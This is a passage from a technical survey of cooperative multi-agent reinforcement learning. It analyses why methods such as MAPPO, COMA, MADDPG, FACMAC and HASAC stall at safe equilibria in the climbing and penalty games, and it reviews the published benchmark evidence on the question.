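In practice, the critic can give each agent a slightly different value if its input combines the global state with that agent's own observation, as Yu and colleagues' did for the StarCraft benchmark. This input still leaves out the partners' current actions, and in a game with only one state the values become the same once they are accurate.

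A more important detail is that Yu and colleagues let agents share one policy network wherever the agents have the same kinds of observations and actions. This helped a great deal in StarCraft. On one hard map the median win rate was 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without. In the climbing game, sharing can add a trap. If nothing in the input tells the agents apart, they must always use the same probabilities. Suppose both play B with probability $b$ and C otherwise. The expected reward is then

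$$5 - 4b + 6b^2,$$

which falls as soon as $b$ rises above zero. The team therefore stays at (C, C), whereas with separate policies agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by moving to B alone. Including an identity number in each observation, as the StarCraft set-up does, makes it possible for the agents to behave differently.

### Where the value of (A, A) gets lost

Agent 1's update depends on its own action and on the advantage. Over many samples in which it plays $a$, the advantage averages out to

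$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid a_1 = a] = \sum_b \pi_2(b)\,r(a,b) - V = \bar Q_1(a) - V,$$

which is the marginal value minus the mean payoff, the same quantity that drove the exact gradient. For action A against a uniform partner, the three possible advantages are 14.44, -26.56 and 3.44, and their mean is -2.89.

In the climbing game, MAPPO's critic holds only one number, the current expected reward, so it cannot represent the value of (A, A). A critic that takes the joint action as input can learn the whole payoff table after the agents have tried each joint action once. But the policy update uses only the entry for the joint action just taken, and in this game that entry equals the reward just received. Replacing the reward with the critic's value would therefore not change any update.

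In longer tasks, a joint-action critic does add information, because it also estimates future rewards. But its value for the best joint action affects the update only when the agents take that action. If each of two agents independently plays A 1% of the time, they take the best joint action, (A, A), once in 10,000 steps on average.

### The equivalence theorem

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy gradients once they have converged. The proof covers multi-step tasks in which each agent has its own actor and sees only part of the situation. With decentralised critics, each agent also has its own critic $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which takes only that agent's history of observations and actions, $h_i$, and its current action, $a_i$. With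 a centralised critic, a single $Q(h, a)$ takes all the agents' histories and current actions.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that each kind of critic has a unique value to which training converges, and that the decentralised critic converges to the average of the centralised one:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\bigr].$$

The second part uses the fact that the other factor in the gradient, $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, depends only on the agent's own history and action. It therefore stays constant while one averages over everything the partners saw and did:

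$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(h,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_i(h_i,a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\bigr].$$

A decentralised critic averages over the other agents' actions while it learns its values. With a centralised critic, this averaging happens later, when the actor combines many samples.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, which in principle means that the actors must change infinitely slowly.
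- Histories have a fixed, finite length, so that the frequency of each history settles down in the long run.
- The actors have the same form of policy under both kinds of critic.
- Both kinds of critic work from histories and do not see the hidden state of the environment.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024), a longer journal version, replaces the second assumption. Lyu and colleagues count how often each history occurs and give later occurrences less weight, which keeps the totals finite without long-run frequencies. They still assume accurate critics, an assumption they call unrealistic.

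### Tests of the theorem

In 2021 Lyu and colleagues ran the climbing game 50 times per method. With either kind of critic, the agents converged to (C, C), worth 5. A fully centralised controller, which chose both actions itself, always found (A, A). The agents with separate policies had probably stalled on the slow stretch near (C, C) described earlier and should move on to (B, B) with more training.

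Agent 1's actions are in the columns of the printed table. One sentence in the 2021 paper also gives the weight on C in agent 1's update as 1.7, which is agent 2's marginal value for C. Agent 1's is 11/3, as the journal version gives it.

A second test used Move Box, a grid world in which two agents must push a heavy box together. The reward is 10 for reaching the nearer destination and 100 for the farther one. Over 20 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled for the nearer destination. The critic type also made little difference in most of the other tasks, including several with no obvious safe equilibrium.

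The results of Yu and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. They compared MAPPO with IPPO, which is the same algorithm with a critic that sees only local information. The two performed similarly on the StarCraft maps. In the card game Hanabi, where each player sees everyone's cards but its own, they scored about the same with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and IPPO 20.75. A centralised critic can therefore be useful, but a gain of this kind is evidence about learning with hidden information and gives little evidence about whether the team would leave a safe equilibrium.

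### More variance in the actors' updates

The two kinds of critic differ in the variance of the gradient across samples. Lyu and colleagues prove that this variance is at least as large with a centralised critic as with decentralised ones. The extra variance is due to the spread of $Q(h,a)$ when the agent's own history and action are fixed, so it comes entirely from what the partners saw and did.

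In the climbing game, a centralised critic makes the policy gradient much noisier. When agent 1 plays A against a uniform partner, a joint-action critic gives 11, -30 or 0, while an accurate decentralised critic gives -6.33 every time. If both methods subtract the mean payoff, the variance of agent 1's single-sample gradient, summed over its three action scores, is about 134 with the centralised critic and 8.5 with the decentralised one. Payoffs also vary much more for A and B than for C, so the updates are noisiest for the actions that need coordination.

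This comparison applies to critics that take actions as input. MAPPO and IPPO both use the sampled reward minus a state value, so their updates are equally noisy in a one-shot game. Although IPPO is decentralised, it has no table of action values averaging out the partner's behaviour in advance.

Lyu and colleagues compared the variance of the gradient under centralised and decentralised critics in a two-action breakfast game, in which cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gives 1 and the other combinations give 0. Over 200 trials, the variance within a trial was zero with decentralised critics and positive with a centralised one. Partners' differing observations are a second source of variance. When they enlarged the grid in a task where two agents must catch a moving target together, performance fell more with the centralised critic.

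In one task, the extra variance may even have led the team to a safer strategy. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening carries a small penalty and gives a hint about where the tiger is. The team receives 20 if both agents open the right door, -50 if both open the tiger's door and -100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic learned to skip listening and open a door they had settled on in advance. This avoids the -100 penalty but gives an average reward of -15. Agents with decentralised critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable policies under the centralised critic, which make it hard for two agents to listen and then open the same door. This explanation is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect of variance in that task.

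### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA was an early attempt to make better use of a centralised critic. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, objected to giving every agent the same temporal-difference error, because this error does not show how much each agent contributed and becomes very noisy when the others explore. Their critic values the joint action, and agent $i$'s advantage is

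$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr).$$

The second term is the counterfactual baseline, which is the value the team could have expected if the partners had done what they did and agent $i$ had chosen again from its policy. Calculating it takes little compute because a neural network can produce the values for all of one agent's actions in a single pass.

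This table shows what the baseline does when agent 1 plays A in the climbing game and both policies are uniform:

| Agent 2's action | Reward minus mean payoff | COMA's advantage | Advantage from an accurate decentralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.44 | 17.33 | -2.89 |
| B | -26.56 | -24.33 | -2.89 |
| C | 3.44 | -1.67 | -2.89 |
| Average | -2.89 | -2.89 | -2.89 |

The averages have to agree. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a method may subtract any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action. Writing $b$ for the baseline, its expected contribution to the gradient is

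$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i)\,b = b\,\nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. COMA's baseline depends on the partners' actions, but this does not affect the argument.

The baseline can still reduce noise, but here it cuts the variance of agent 1's one-sample gradient only from 134 to 125. It removes the part of the reward that depends on agent 2's action alone, while most of the variation in the climbing game comes from the combination of the two actions.

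Better credit assignment, working out how much each agent contributed to the result, does not solve relative overgeneralisation. COMA measures whether an action was good given what the partner did. Suppose a team has settled on (B, B) and agent 1 tries A. The reward is -30, agent 1's advantage is about -37 and agent 2's is about 0. COMA correctly assigns the loss to agent 1, but agent 1 was also the first to try its half of the best joint action.

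Foerster and colleagues prove only that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy. In the journal version of their own paper, Lyu and colleagues add that this convergence argument holds only when the environment is fully observable, because COMA's critic uses the state.

### Why a centralised actor escapes

A centralised actor has one probability for each joint action, so it has nine probabilities to adjust in the climbing game. Its gradient contains $\nabla \log \pi(a_1, a_2)$, which depends on both actions. The averaging step in the proof therefore fails, because this factor is no longer constant across agent 2's actions.

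Starting from equal probabilities, the gradient for the score of (A, A) is $(11 + 3.44)/9 \approx 1.60$, and the next largest is 1.16, for (B, B). The reward of -30 for (A, B) lowers the probability of (A, B) without lowering the probability of (A, A). This explains why the centralised controller of Lyu and colleagues succeeded on the same payoffs. But such a controller needs every agent's observations when it acts, which decentralised execution rules out.

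### When the assumptions fail

Critics never fully converge in real training, and the effect of this depends on how the method uses them. In MAPPO with $\lambda = 1$, the critic's value serves only as a baseline, so an inaccurate value makes the updates noisier without changing their expected direction. With a lower $\lambda$, the advantage also depends on the critic's estimate of the next state's value. A critic trained mostly on episodes where partners failed to cooperate may undervalue states from which cooperation could begin.

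Decentralised action values also go out of date whenever the partners' policies change. Suppose agent 2 moves from uniform play to playing A 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly. Agent 1's marginal values are now 5.8 for A and 1.1 for C. A decentralised critic that has not yet been updated still holds -6.33 and 3.67, so agent 1 keeps moving towards C. A joint-action critic's table is still correct, and its samples immediately favour A on average.

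A centralised critic may help a team that has already begun to cooperate, but it does not help the team begin. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which centralised critics usually give less biased value estimates and decentralised critics give steadier updates. They do not expect either to do better on every task.

The main addition in the journal version is an analysis of another kind of error, which arises when the critic sees the hidden state. The actor knows only its history, whereas a state-based critic averages over all the histories that could have led to the same state, so its values don't reflect how much the agents know. Lyu and colleagues work through a Dec-Tiger policy that listens twice and then opens the more promising door. The state-based value of listening is -18.175 wherever the tiger is. The correct value is -16.175 at the start and strongly positive once both agents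 have heard the tiger on the left twice, because they are about to open the right door with near certainty. Since the two state values are equal, no weighting of them can reproduce this difference.

They prove that the gradient can be biased when the critic takes only the state, so the equivalence theorem no longer applies. A critic that takes both the state and the histories is unbiased, but in theory it has the highest variance of the unbiased critics they studied. They still recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task because its values are easier to learn in practice. State-only critics did well on most of the StarCraft maps tested, where an agent's current observation usually contains most of the information it needs.

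In Move Box, the state-based critic led the team to the farther destination, which pays 100, while the history-based critics did not. This exception is weak support for state-based critics as a remedy, because the proof shows that they can bias the gradient but gives no reason to expect the bias to point towards the optimal equilibrium. In a recycling task where two robots must work together to collect large items, none of the critics led the team to cooperate. The bias cannot arise in the climbing game, which has only one state and no hidden information.

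The theorem also does not cover off-policy methods such as MADDPG, whose actors follow the slope of the critic's value instead of weighting sampled actions.

### Do newer advantage estimators change the conclusion?

More recent work tries to give each agent its own advantage over many steps. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, point out that MAPPO gives all agents the same advantage, while COMA gives separate advantages but looks only one step ahead. Their estimator, GPAE, learns COMA's baseline directly. Writing it as $B_i(s, a_{-i})$, the advantage is

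$$A_{i,t} = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \bigl(r_{t+l} + \gamma B_{i,t+l+1} - B_{i,t+l}\bigr).$$

Kim and colleagues prove that, with $\lambda = 1$ and data from the current policies, this estimate has the same expected value as COMA's advantage and so gives the correct policy gradient. In the climbing game, that gradient leads away from A. A one-shot game has no later steps, so for any $\lambda$, GPAE with an accurate baseline gives the same values as the COMA column in the table above.

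An earlier multi-step estimator, difference advantage estimation (DAE), subtracts an estimate of the reward averaged over the agent's own action. Kim and colleagues note that this can bias the gradient. In a one-shot game, the subtracted term is another baseline that leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In longer tasks, it can change the gradient's direction because an agent's earlier action affects later rewards, but nothing in the formula steers that change towards the optimal equilibrium.

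GPAE does improve results on harder benchmarks. Kim and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps, with five random seeds per task, on a fast version of the StarCraft benchmark and on simulated robots whose joints are separate agents. On the StarCraft map with five units against six, MAPPO won 3.1% of games, GPAE with only fresh data won 8.8%, and GPAE with reused data won 93.7%, so most of the gain on that map came from reusing data.

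The version that reuses data reweights old samples by how much more or less likely the current policies are to take the same actions. The proof that the gradient is unbiased requires the full weights, but the practical method caps them to limit noise. Capping may therefore shift the gradient's expected direction somewhat, but the caps depend on how far the policies have changed and do not single out joint actions with high rewards.

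Kim and colleagues also tested credit assignment directly, by making one of three StarCraft units stop at random 5% of the time. GPAE penalised that unit more clearly than the other estimators. A clearer penalty is useful when the team's usual behaviour is good and one agent departs from it. At a safe equilibrium, however, the departing agent may be trying to cooperate, and a more precise estimator still penalises it.

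### What a single sample still contains

The theorem concerns averages, and a single sampled advantage contains more than the average does. These are agent 1's possible advantages in the climbing game with uniform policies:

| Agent 1's action | With A | With B | With C | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.44 | -26.56 | 3.44 | -2.89 | 14.44 |
| B | -26.56 | 10.44 | 3.44 | -4.22 | 10.44 |
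| C | 3.44 | 9.44 | 8.44 | 7.11 | 9.44 |

Action C has the highest average result, but A has the highest best result. The training data contains information about (A, A) whenever both agents try A together, but this information is lost when the actor averages that sample with those in which the partner did something else. Optimistic methods reweight the samples before the actor averages them.

An accurate decentralised action-value critic gives the same value, -2.89, every time agent 1 plays A, so an optimistic rule applied to its output cannot pick out the good outcomes. MAPPO's sampled advantages, and those of COMA and GPAE, keep the good and bad outcomes separate. An optimistic update needs this variation in this game, although it also makes ordinary updates less stable.

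## Choosing between on-policy and off-policy training

An on-policy method averages returns over the partners' current behaviour, while an off-policy method may also include their behaviour from much earlier in training. In the climbing game, action C has the highest average return in both cases if the agents start from uniform policies, so changing the type of training does not by itself remove relative overgeneralisation. The choice does affect how quickly an agent can respond once its partners begin to cooperate, and how much new data the team needs.

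Figures for the climbing game again come directly from the payoffs unless a source is named.

### How old partner behaviour enters MADDPG

MADDPG's actors output an action directly instead of a set of probabilities. If $\mu_i(h_i)$ is the action that agent $i$'s policy chooses given its history, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(h_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(h_i)}\Bigr],$$

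where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer. An update works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a past state and joint action from the buffer.
2. It replaces agent $i$'s stored action with the one agent $i$ would choose now, but keeps the partners' stored actions.
3. It works out from the critic how the value would change if agent $i$'s action changed slightly.
4. It adjusts agent $i$'s policy in the direction that raises the value.

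*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) attributes MADDPG's vulnerability to relative overgeneralisation to its use of stored partner actions when updating each agent's policy. These actions may be very different from what the partners would do now, so an agent can learn an action that suits arbitrary partners rather than its current ones.

Old data does less harm to the critic because the critic takes the joint action as input. A stored sample of (A, B) in the climbing game still has the correct reward of -30, even if the agents now rarely play that combination.

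To see the effect on the actor, suppose the critic represents the full payoff matrix $M$ exactly and interpolates linearly between its entries. The critic's value is $x_1^\top M x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe the two agents' actions, and its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $M x_2$. Averaging this gradient over the buffer gives agent 1's marginal values against the buffer's mix of partner actions.

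Take the earlier example in which agent 2 moves from random play to playing A 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly. The table shows how agent 1's values depend on how much of the buffer is recent:

| Share of the buffer from agent 2's new policy | Value of A | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.80 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 2.77 | 1.74 |
| 50% | -0.27 | 2.38 |
| 25% | -3.30 | 3.03 |
| 0% | -6.33 | 3.67 |

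An on-policy agent would start to prefer A at once, but agent 1 does so only when about 68% of the buffer comes from the new policy. Until then it keeps moving towards C, which weakens agent 2's reason to play A.

Old data can also delay the move from (C, C) to (B, B). Suppose agent 1 now always plays C, but part of the buffer dates from when it acted at random. Agent 2 prefers B to C only once this older data makes up less than 12% of the buffer. An off-policy team may therefore stay at a reward of 5 for longer than we would expect from its current policies.

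### FACMAC's centralised gradient

FACMAC (factored multi-agent centralised policy gradients) is an off-policy method that changes both MADDPG's critic and its gradient. Its critic computes a utility for each agent and combines these into one value for the team. Its gradient draws states and histories from the buffer, but takes every agent's action from the current policies:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \mu\;\nabla_\mu Q_{tot}(h, \mu_1(h_1), \dots, \mu_n(h_n), s)\bigr].$$

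Peng and colleagues tested the gradient in a continuous matrix game in which each of two agents picks a number. The reward rises gradually along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Everywhere else, the agents receive a small punishment that grows with distance from (0, 0). An agent that moves away from zero alone is therefore punished, even though both agents would get higher rewards by moving along the path together.

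MADDPG got stuck at a local optimum within 200,000 steps. With the new gradient and an otherwise unchanged critic, it reliably found the optimal policy.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for this. Every partner action is current, and the gradient optimises over all agents' actions jointly instead of one agent at a time. The second reason is weaker than it sounds. If the agents have separate actors, the chain rule gives agent 1's part of the new gradient as

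$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\mu_1(h_1)\;\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial a_1}\bigg|_{a=\mu(h)},$$

which is MADDPG's formula with agent 2's current action in place of its stored one. For a smooth critic, the slope along the diagonal is also just the sum of the slopes along the two axes. If neither agent can gain from a small change of its own, a small joint change does not help either.

A narrow enough path has a sharp ridge where this rule does not apply, but a neural network will usually smooth the ridge out. The experiment is good evidence that the new gradient works better in this game, but weaker evidence that joint optimisation is the reason. Fresh partner actions, the critic's smoothing of the path, or a shared actor that moves both agents together could each have contributed.

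### Does sampling current partners overcome the problem?

Peng and colleagues sample all actions from the current policies to overcome relative overgeneralisation. This does not work in general, because on-policy methods also learn from their partners' current policies and still fail. Zhao and colleagues report results for three on-policy methods in the climbing game, repeated 25 times per episode, where the optimal return is 275. MAPPO scored 175, as did HAPPO, a related method that updates the agents one after another. HATRPO, a close relative of HAPPO, scored 150.

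With the linear critic described above, replacing stored partner actions with current ones turns the average slope into the ordinary marginal values, which favour C when the partner acts uniformly at random. The corrected off-policy update therefore points away from A, as the on-policy update does.

Zhao and colleagues describe FACMAC's sampling as a form of optimism because they expect newer partner policies to produce higher values. In the climbing game, however, higher values can leave agent 1's preference unchanged. If agent 2 switches from random play to always playing C, agent 1's value for A rises from -6.33 to 0, but its value for C also rises, from 3.67 to 5, so agent 1 still prefers C.

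Another experiment by Peng and colleagues limits the claim. In the same continuous matrix game, the standard version of FACMAC settled on a suboptimal policy within 200,000 steps, as MADDPG did. Only a version with a less restricted critic found the optimum.

The standard critic is monotonic, so the team's value never falls when one agent's utility rises. It therefore cannot represent games in which an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what its partner does. In the climbing game, for example, agent 1's best action is A if agent 2 plays A, B if agent 2 plays B and C if agent 2 plays C.

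The less restricted critic performed about as well as the standard one on easy StarCraft maps, but significantly worse on harder ones. The new gradient helped MADDPG on one StarCraft map, but on a harder map MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient. On a simulated swimming robot, the new gradient made no difference with two agents but helped FACMAC significantly with ten.

Zhao and colleagues also compared FACMAC with OptiMAPPO, their optimistic version of MAPPO, on nine simulated-robot tasks. OptiMAPPO had the higher average return on all nine, with 6,888 against FACMAC's 5,379 on one task and 6,104 against 308 on another. These gaps are weak evidence about relative overgeneralisation, because the two methods also differ in their critics, their use of data and their type of policy.

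### The 2021 benchmark

Later papers most often repeat the matrix-game scores from the benchmark that Papoudakis and colleagues published in its final form in 2021. They ran each game as an episode of 25 identical rounds, so always playing (A, A) in the climbing game gives a return of 275 and always playing (B, B) gives 175. In the penalty game, the optimum gives 250 and the safe equilibrium gives 50.

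Each method had five training runs with different random seeds. On-policy methods trained for 2.5 million steps and off-policy methods for 250,000, because off-policy methods reuse old data. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that this is fair because on-policy training is not generally slower if the simulator is fast. The reported score is the average return at the evaluation point where that average was highest, so it may overstate the performance of a method whose returns later fell.

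The table also includes independent Q-learning, IPPO and IA2C, which is MAA2C with local critics. VDN and QMIX learn a team value that combines separate values for each agent.

| Method | Data | Climbing score | Five returns that fit the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, MAA2C, IPPO, IA2C | On-policy | 175 ± 0 | 175, 175, 175, 175, 175 |
| COMA | On-policy | 185 ± 48.99 | 275, 175, 175, 175, 125 |
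| MADDPG | Off-policy | 170 ± 10 | 175, 175, 175, 175, 150 |
| Independent Q-learning | Off-policy | 195 ± 67.82 | 275, 275, 175, 125, 125 |
| VDN, QMIX | Off-policy | 175 ± 54.77 | 275, 175, 175, 125, 125 |

In the penalty game, every method scored about 250 at k = 0 and about 50 at k = -25, -50, -75 and -100.

The last column is an inference from the published averages and 95% confidence intervals. It assumes that each run repeated one joint action throughout the episode and that the interval is two standard errors on either side. For independent Q-learning, the five returns add up to 975, which gives the average of 195. Their squared distances from the average add up to 23,000, so

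$$2\sqrt{\frac{23{,}000}{4 \times 5}} \approx 67.82,$$

which matches the published figure. Under these assumptions, no other combination of climbing-game returns fits both numbers, and the same is true of the other rows.

Independent Q-learning therefore appears to have found the optimum in two of five runs, and COMA in one. The averages don't show where individual runs ended. MAPPO and QMIX both averaged 175, but all of MAPPO's runs apparently stopped at (B, B), while QMIX's ended at three different joint actions. The result of MADDPG's odd run is consistent with the team ending at (C, B), one step short of (B, B).

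These results don't show that off-policy training is better at finding the optimum. On this reading, four of the 20 off-policy runs succeeded, as did one of the 25 on-policy runs. If the type of training made no difference, a split at least this favourable to off-policy methods would occur about 11% of the time. All four off-policy successes also came from Q-learning methods, while MADDPG, the only off-policy actor-critic method in the comparison, had none.

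Another disadvantage of MADDPG is that it needs actions that vary smoothly, so Papoudakis and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax, which approximates a discrete choice with a smooth one. They attribute MADDPG's low scores in two of their grid worlds to the bias this approximation introduces. MADDPG's results therefore don't isolate the effect of a replay buffer.

Later papers sometimes copy these scores, and the copies can look like independent confirmation. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient for Cooperative Tasks* (2023), the first version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, reprints the averages without the intervals and concludes that the methods fail to solve the games. Without the intervals, readers can't tell from the table that some runs had probably reached the optimum.

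### The conflict over MAPPO in the penalty game

Christianos and colleagues found instead that MAPPO and MAA2C both converged to an optimal equilibrium with the same penalty matrix at k = -100. Both methods still failed in the climbing game with two agents and with three. In their introduction, they write that they corroborate the earlier benchmark's findings, but their penalty-game results for these two methods differ from the benchmark's.

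The two papers share several authors, and both used five seeds per method. Their descriptions differ in these respects:

| | Papoudakis and colleagues | Christianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy networks | Shared between agents in the main results, with each agent's identity as an input | Separate for each agent |
| Choice of settings | Best maximum return over three seeds | Best return averaged over training and five seeds |
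| Bonus for random behaviour | One of several adjustable options in the software | Starts large and shrinks during training |
| Main measure | Average return at the best evaluation point | Average return throughout training, with each run's maximum shown separately |

Christianos and colleagues also describe collecting data from ten parallel copies of the game and training the critics on multi-step returns. These may be further differences.

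Neither paper identifies the cause. Papoudakis and colleagues ran their methods with and without shared networks, and found that sharing improved average returns in every environment except the matrix games. That comparison averages over all nine methods, so it does not show what happened to MAPPO.

A third result, from Zhao and colleagues, agrees with the 2021 benchmark. They computed MAPPO's advantages from one step at a time to reduce noise, and report a return of 50 at every penalty from -25 to -100. The evidence therefore supports the claim that MAPPO can fail in the harsh penalty game, but not that it always does. MAPPO fails more consistently in the climbing game, where all three papers report failure.

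Christianos and colleagues also found little sign that the choice between on-policy and off-policy training decides the outcome. They tested algorithms on all 21 structurally different two-action no-conflict games in which no agent is indifferent between outcomes. On-policy MAA2C and off-policy independent Q-learning both failed to consistently solve the same three games, all of which resemble the stag hunt. QPLEX, an off-policy method that can represent more complicated team values than QMIX can, found the optimum in both the penalty game and the two-agent climbing game.

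### HASAC and the effect of randomness

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed HASAC (heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic), an off-policy method that rewards agents for keeping their policies random. It maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \Bigl(r_t + \alpha \sum_i \mathcal{H}(\pi_i)\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random a policy is and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that randomness is worth.

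Like FACMAC, HASAC draws states from the buffer and actions from the current policies when it updates an actor. These methods therefore differ in what they reuse:

| Method | States in the actor's update | Partner actions in the actor's update |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Recent | Recent |
| MADDPG | Replay buffer | Replay buffer |
| FACMAC | Replay buffer | Current policies |
| HASAC | Replay buffer | Current policies |

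Liu and colleagues prove that exact HASAC updates never lower the objective and converge to a quantal response equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, agents favour better actions without always choosing the best one:

$$\pi_i(a_i) \propto \exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\bigl[Q(a_i, a_{-i})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

*Light Aircraft Game* (2025) presents HASAC as a response to convergence on suboptimal equilibria and cites these guarantees. But they do not determine which quantal response equilibrium the team will reach, and the formula still contains the marginal value. In the climbing game, exact updates from uniform policies at a temperature of 5 end with agent 1 playing A about 0.4% of the time and agent 2 about 1.5%. The agents mostly mix B and C.

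Liu and colleagues tested HASAC against MAPPO and HAPPO in a different shared-reward game, with equilibria worth 5 at (A, A), 10 at (B, B) and 20 at (C, C). Both agents initially played A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. MAPPO and HAPPO settled at (A, A), while HASAC reached (C, C).

The result depended on the temperature. At 1, HASAC had too little randomness and also ended at (A, A), the worse equilibrium. At 5, it always played the better one, (C, C). Higher temperatures made it too random to do so consistently, and it played (C, C) 91% of the time at 10 and only 56% at 15.

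This game is an easier test than the climbing game. The probabilities at temperatures of 10 and 15 fit the equilibrium formula if every mismatched pair of actions gives a reward of about -20. These would then be the marginal values:

| Partner's policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | -5.0 | -14.0 | -12.0 |
| Uniform | -11.7 | -10.0 | -6.7 |

The optimal action already has the highest value against a uniform partner, so ordinary policy gradient starting from uniform policies would also reach (C, C). A method can escape the bad start by making the policies more random early on. In the climbing game, making them more random would return the agents to a point from which averaging leads away from the optimum. HASAC's success is therefore evidence that it can recover from a poor starting policy, but not that it can overcome relative overgeneralisation.

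HASAC performed best on 31 of the 35 larger tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. They gave all methods the same number of steps on each of eight StarCraft maps. HASAC's median win rate was higher than HAPPO's on seven maps and higher than MAPPO's on six. On the map with five units against six, it won 90% of games, compared with 77.5% for HAPPO and 75% for MAPPO.

Liu and colleagues attribute several of these gains to escaping suboptimal equilibria, but better use of data could also explain them. In three difficult tasks with simulated robot hands, they blame low sample efficiency for the on-policy methods' failure within 10 million steps. A team that has not yet learned enough can have the same low return as a team at a suboptimal equilibrium.

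Replay alone does not explain HASAC's results either. On a simulated four-legged robot, a version with deterministic policies and fixed exploration noise reached a lower return and varied more between runs. FOP, an older method that also rewards randomness, won no games on three of the StarCraft maps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the best joint policy can be split into individual ones.

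### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not isolated the effect of on-policy or off-policy training on relative overgeneralisation. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared five on-policy and six off-policy methods on fully cooperative tasks, and found that many methods with leading results in StarCraft and simulated football may do worse than standard ones on these tasks.

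Papadopoulos and colleagues include a task, Box Pushing, that has the structure of a stag hunt. Two agents can push small boxes alone, but the large box gives the highest reward and moves only if both push it at once. The benchmark does not include MADDPG, FACMAC or HASAC, and most of its off-policy methods are forms of Q-learning. A difference between the on-policy and off-policy methods could therefore come as much from how they choose actions as from the age of their data. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report training times, which matter because a method that needs fewer steps may need more computing per step.

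*QSIM* (2026), which proposes a Q-learning method, still uses the climbing game to test whether agents can escape local optima. It lists the cell worth 5 as one of these optima, although that cell is not an equilibrium. A team that stops there needs more training or exploration to reach even (B, B), so treating the cell as a final outcome would confuse slow learning with relative overgeneralisation.

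## Testing a stalled team and deciding whether to leave the safe equilibrium

Relative overgeneralisation is only one possible reason a team's return stops improving. The agents may never have found the better strategy, or they may just need more training, and the return curve looks much the same in each case. Four checks can distinguish most of these causes. Most of the checks have precedents in published work, but combining them into one procedure is a reasoned proposal rather than established practice.

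Figures for the matrix games and for single decisions in larger tasks come directly from the payoffs unless a source is named.

### Comparing the team with the best known joint action

The first check is to record what the agents do with exploration turned off and compare it with the best joint action. In a matrix game, one can find that action by trying every cell. In a larger task, a scripted policy or a calculation can supply the target. For example, Christianos and colleagues calculated that the best joint policy in the grid world Boulder Push earns 1.35 per agent on average.

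If the critic takes joint actions as input, one can also search it for the joint action it rates highest. There are three informative results:

- The critic rates another joint action above the team's own, and the simulator confirms this. The actors are not using information that the critic has, as happens in relative overgeneralisation.
- The simulator finds a better joint action that the critic rates poorly. Either the agents have rarely tried it or the critic can't represent its value.
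- The critic's favourite does badly in the simulator. The critic is overestimating it, so the search says little about the team.

MAPPO's critic doesn't take actions as input, so a MAPPO team needs the simulator.

Another test compares the agents' estimates of return. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) flags a starting state when agents with separate action values estimate very different returns from it. According to the paper, such disagreement is not meaningful in actor-critic methods with a shared critic. The test would also miss a settled safe equilibrium, because two Q-learners that always play (B, B) in the climbing game both estimate a return of 7. One of the paper's criteria for failure is a return two standard deviations below the team's own average, and a team that always plays (B, B) never meets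 it.

### Changing one agent, then several

The second check starts by freezing all agents except one and training that agent to find a better policy. If any agent gains this way, the team has not reached an equilibrium and needs more training or exploration. In the climbing game, an agent on a team stalled at (C, C) could gain this way.

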